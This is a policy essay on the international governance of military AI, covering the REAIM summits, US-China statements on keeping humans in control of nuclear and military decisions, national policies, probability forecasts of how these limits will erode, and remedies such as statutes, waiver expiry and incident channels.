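The Biden administration launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse it agree to use military AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control" and to minimise accidents and unintended bias (Lieber Institute, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*). By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed it (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*). They held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but "the process stopped" after the change of administration in 2025 (Just Security, *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*). The declaration has no inspectors or deadlines, so the United States could abandon the work without renouncing the text.

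The REAIM summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started, have lost the support of both leading AI powers.

| Summit | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) gives the figures for the first two, and the list in Spain's Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) gives the third. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed on the day. The 2026 text sets out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, robust testing and sharing information on national oversight "where consistent with national security". Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said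 some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. Several delegates instead blamed poor relations between Washington and Europe.

Britain, France and Ukraine signed. So did Finland, one of the five countries that had just left the mine ban, but the other four, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, did not. Those four may be reluctant to accept new limits next to Russia, or they may not have wanted to differ from the United States.

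The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear accepting tighter ones than their adversaries. The United States instead cited national sovereignty, innovation and the danger of "a global governance regime" when it voted in October 2025 against a UN resolution on responsible military AI that it had previously supported. Those reasons don't depend on an adversary having broken any limit, so evidence of Chinese restraint would not rebut them.

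CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* notes that the American and Chinese delegations were both much smaller in Spain than in Seoul. According to RSIS, nobody had agreed to hold a fourth summit as of late February.

### What Washington and Beijing have said about human control

The Seoul text of September 2024 called for human control and involvement in "all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment" (Fortune, 2024). China rejected the document mainly because of that passage, according to Just Security. Two months later, in Lima, President Xi Jinping accepted a narrower statement when he and President Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries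 had made this statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

The Lima sentence covers the decision to launch but not the warnings and target lists that inform it. A president could keep the promise and still launch because software had mistaken a flock of birds for missiles.

In October 2024 a related American rule, set out in a Biden memorandum, prohibited the use of AI to get round the existing protocols for launching nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Trump's June memorandum rescinded and replaced Biden's, as Fudan University (2026) notes in a Chinese analysis. The change doesn't mean that anyone wants software to launch nuclear weapons.

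The best reason to expect this limit to hold is that leaders don't want to relax it. They would gain little from giving up the decision and could lose a great deal from a false alarm. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation if a first strike killed its leaders. Its designers considered making it fully automatic, but the military kept duty officers in the final step. The Soviet government kept people in the decision even while it was secretly breaking the treaty banning biological weapons.

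The nuclear promise is therefore a useful test of the earlier comparison. Either government can abandon it alone, so it should fail if control matters most, but it should survive if military usefulness does.

RSIS reports that all nuclear powers either voted against a 2025 UN resolution about AI in nuclear command systems or abstained. It suggests that they don't want others to set conditions on their arsenals.

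The understanding of November 2026 is much broader and much weaker. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent added that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A single drone strike involves a military decision but is hardly a major action, so the first limit would cover it and the second would not. An official could also later argue that the understanding doesn't cover a targeting program because it is ordinary software and not super intelligence.

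*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Bessent described the agreement to CNBC, but that neither side has explained how it will work. China's formula from the September summit was that AI should be "always under human control" (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). This sounds stricter than Bessent's version, because an operator with 20 seconds to approve a strike is involved but may have little control.

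### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
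- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement does not mention military use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's principle that humans must "always retain control over AI systems" would cover weapons if governments took it literally, but they could easily exempt military systems, as the European Union's AI Act does for those used exclusively for military purposes.

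Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. That will be difficult, since Trump rejected global AI regulation on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). An agreement that leaves out the armed forces would be easier for both governments to sign.

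### British, French and Chinese policy

Britain promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in its weapons, a phrase as flexible as the American one. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined. The Ministry of Defence can therefore change what the promise means in practice without changing its wording.

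France is adopting military AI quickly. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student project for the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that France created a defence AI agency in 2024 and plans to spend €2 billion by 2030. It warns of risks where France has not clearly specified standards for testing and oversight. In 2021 the Defence Ethics Committee, which set France's limits on augmented soldiers, rejected "fully autonomous" lethal weapons, by which it meant systems that could change their own mission without human approval. But it accepted partially autonomous weapons that stay within limits set by a commander.

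China's definition is even narrower. Breaking Defense reports that China usually counts a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and "cannot be terminated", so China can support a ban while building almost any weapon that a human can shut off. Grantland and colleagues describe Chinese work on drone swarms and an autonomous combat vehicle, but quote an assessment that the maturity of such systems "cannot be assessed with high confidence". An American official would need better evidence than this to claim that China has already removed human control.

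### Nine forecasts

The table uses the scoring rules from the earlier comparison but leaves out four features that barely differ among these commitments. Most of the texts are public, and rival powers can usually respond in kind. None of the commitments provides for fully independent review of particular military uses or gives the people harmed a reliable way to stop those uses. The percentages are judgements that start from the historical odds and adjust for the length of each forecast and for how much the armed forces want what the limit forbids.

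| Commitment | Who can undo it | Precise | Wanted | Forecast | Chance | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier usage terms | Inside? | Yes | Yes | Dropped openly by the end of 2027 | 80% | The Pentagon publicly accepts a contract that bars a use it considers lawful |
| Directive 3000.09 | Inside | No | Yes? | Keeps its key phrase but covers less by the end of 2028 | 75% | The phrase goes, or the senior reviews stay at least as wide with no waivers |
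| 2023 Declaration | Inside | No | Yes? | Idle on paper until January 2029 | 90% | Washington renounces it or calls another plenary |
| REAIM texts | Inside | No | Yes? | No American or Chinese endorsement of a new text by the end of 2027 | 85% | Either country endorses one |
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | Inside | Yes? | No | Holds through 2030 | 95% | Either country lets software order a launch |
| Military AI understanding, 2026 | Inside | No | Yes | No agreed public definition by the end of 2027 | 85% | A joint text defines "major military actions" |
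| Manchester Compact | Not yet agreed | No | Yes? | Any text adopted in 2027 sets no limits on military AI | 85% | The G20 adopts such a limit |
| British and French policies | Inside | No | Yes? | Wording survives through 2028 without a measurable minimum of human review | 80% | Either government drops its promise or sets such a minimum |
| China's support for a ban | Inside | Yes | No | Holds through 2028 because it forbids little | 90% | Beijing withdraws its support or adopts a broad definition |

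Supplier terms are marked with a question mark because a contract formally requires both parties' agreement, but the Pentagon can choose another supplier. If several limits that the services want to be rid of are still in force on these dates, the comparison exaggerates the danger of insider control.

A change in politics could prove the forecasts wrong. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, as saying that the political winds had "shifted in our direction" as capabilities increased. Congress restored the limits on interrogation after Abu Ghraib, and Biden restored those on landmines. A serious accident with military AI could also lead to limits being restored.

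### Early signs to watch

Erosion is easier to stop before people have got used to it. Four things that happened in the earlier cases would be worth looking for:

- One approval for a whole family of drones, or for every future version of a model, would resemble Wilber Brucker's blanket approval of drug tests in 1959.
- A new label may move a system outside a rule. The Army called Operation Top Hat a "local field exercise", and a program that in effect picks targets could become "decision support".
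- The Pentagon may keep waivers of the autonomous weapon reviews unpublished, as it could with the Gulf War waivers, so the first news of one may come from Congress.
- NASA had cut its safety and quality staff before *Challenger*, as the presidential commission found. The Pentagon's operational test office has already lost about half its people, so the next sign would be weapons entering service with thinner test reports.

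A single sign proves little, because armies do run exercises and a new label is sometimes more accurate than the old one. A label change would be more worrying if it came just before a review was due, or if the office that wanted the weapon also chose the label.

### Does the history transfer to AI?

AI differs from nerve gas in ways that could make the old cases a poor guide. Nerve gas has few uses except as a weapon, but the same AI model that drafts office emails can also help plan a raid. According to Grantland and colleagues, American forces used Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, though the details remain unconfirmed. A ban on the technology itself is therefore unrealistic, so limits have to apply to particular uses.

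Tear gas is the closest precedent for military AI because it also has civilian uses, and its use by police helped to excuse its use in battle. This is a reason to expect limits on AI to erode more easily than limits on nerve agents.

AI also changes faster than weapons used to. Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release. If a thorough review takes 90 days and a supplier releases a model every month, three newer models will be available by the time the first passes. Officials will be tempted to approve future versions in advance. Edgewood's researchers stretched old approvals in a similar way in 1957.

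Outsiders will struggle to tell whether an army is keeping its promises about AI. Satellite photographs disproved the missile gap, but a satellite cannot photograph the software setting that determines whether a drone waits for its pilot, and nobody yet has an equivalent tool for checking software. Soviet and American officials had similar trouble checking each other's germ laboratories, and false beliefs about those laboratories did great damage.

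The role of private companies is newer. Edgewood's doctors worked for the Army, whereas AI companies have other customers, outspoken employees and a reputation to protect. They could be outside organisations that care how the military behaves, as the Seventh-day Adventist church was for Operation Whitecoat. But the Pentagon found another AI supplier within hours, while the Army couldn't easily have found another church with 2,300 willing volunteers.

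Software has an advantage over the older cases because it can record what it recommended, what the operator saw and how long the operator took. Edgewood's records were far poorer. Complete logs would make erosion of ethical limits much easier to detect, provided someone outside the programme could read them.

The people and procedures involved have changed less than the technology. A secretary can still issue a memorandum, a general counsel can still choose which legal opinion to follow, and commanders still want whatever might save their troops. These conditions led to similar results with drugs, tear gas and interrogation, which had little in common technically. The history should therefore be a better guide to how officials will treat limits on AI than to what the technology will do.

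### When an unsafe system also harms its user

Some people expect AI safety to hold up better than ethical restraint because the military has a selfish reason to want it. An army may gain from gassing its enemies, but it loses battles if its drones attack the wrong targets. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 directive, relies partly on this argument when he predicts that the Pentagon will want reliable weapons.

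The record of weapons that failed their own users only partly supports this claim. The US Navy entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which it had barely tested with live warheads because of the expense. The torpedo ran too deep and often failed to explode, so submarine crews risked their lives to fire duds. The bureau that had designed it blamed the crews, and the Navy did not fix the main faults until the autumn of 1943.

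In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen. Ten days later, another battery killed a US Navy pilot. A Pentagon advisory panel found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. The Army's strong incentive to avoid killing friendly pilots did not prevent the second death.

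Self-interest may not be enough to keep militaries cautious. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, rivals cut their precautions even though a disaster ruins the winner too. The people who set the schedule are also rarely aboard the submarine or the aircraft.

Self-interest helps get a fault fixed when the fault is frequent and the user can see it. Submarine officers eventually proved that their torpedoes were defective by firing them at nets and cliffs, and a drone that keeps crashing will get the same attention. But if software mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the operator may record a success, and the farmer's family has no way to report the error. The military therefore has much stronger reasons to fix navigation errors than errors in identifying civilians. Rare failures with enormous consequences also get too little attention, because years without an accident look like proof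 of safety.

So the argument justifies some optimism about reliability but very little about civilian protection. It also gives no reason to expect restraint if a reliable system makes wrongdoing easier.

### Remedies with a track record

Writing limits into law has the best record of the proposed remedies, as the statutes on research consent and interrogation show. But Congress can weaken its own rules, as it did when it allowed waivers of research consent in 2001. A statute that requires "appropriate" judgment would also entrench a vague word. The Senate's requirements for supervision, intervention and target records would constrain the military more than that word would.

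Publishing waiver counts may not be enough, since NASA recorded its waivers before *Challenger* and they had still become routine. The Pentagon should also publish how many weapons it submitted for review, rejected and exempted, because a low waiver count may only mean that officials are using exemptions instead. It could do this without naming any weapon.

Expiry dates worked for the Gulf War waivers, but the "interim" rule behind them had no fixed end and lasted almost nine years. An AI waiver should lapse automatically and should cover one version of one system, so that it doesn't carry over to a supplier's update. A commander might lose a useful weapon if a waiver expired during an emergency, but a deputy secretary could prevent that by renewing the waiver in advance.

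Independent investigations have helped when the investigators could get the evidence and publish it. The closed inquest into Ronald Maddison's death achieved far less than the public one half a century later. The presidential commission on *Challenger* exposed failures that NASA's own reviews had missed, though the later loss of *Columbia* showed that exposure doesn't guarantee reform. A permanent board for military AI accidents would need the right to seize logs before the unit or the supplier could change them. It could keep technical details secret and still publish the cause.

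Countries could also share information about accidents without revealing how their weapons work. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) favours measures that prevent accidents without "unrealistic constraints" on innovation. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is an encouraging precedent, because American and Soviet naval officers met every year to discuss dangerous manoeuvres and serious incidents became less common. But a channel doesn't help if one side refuses to use it, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon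 in February 2023.

Full verification between states is much further away. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors helped confirm the destruction of 2,692 American and Soviet missiles, and Americans watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years. The germ weapons convention had no inspections of this kind, and the Soviet Union violated it on an enormous scale. AI weapons would be harder to inspect than missiles, because a drone could receive different software the night after it passed an inspection. Governments might still exchange test procedures or invite observers to exercises, which would show what a system can do under supervision but not how an army would use it in a war.
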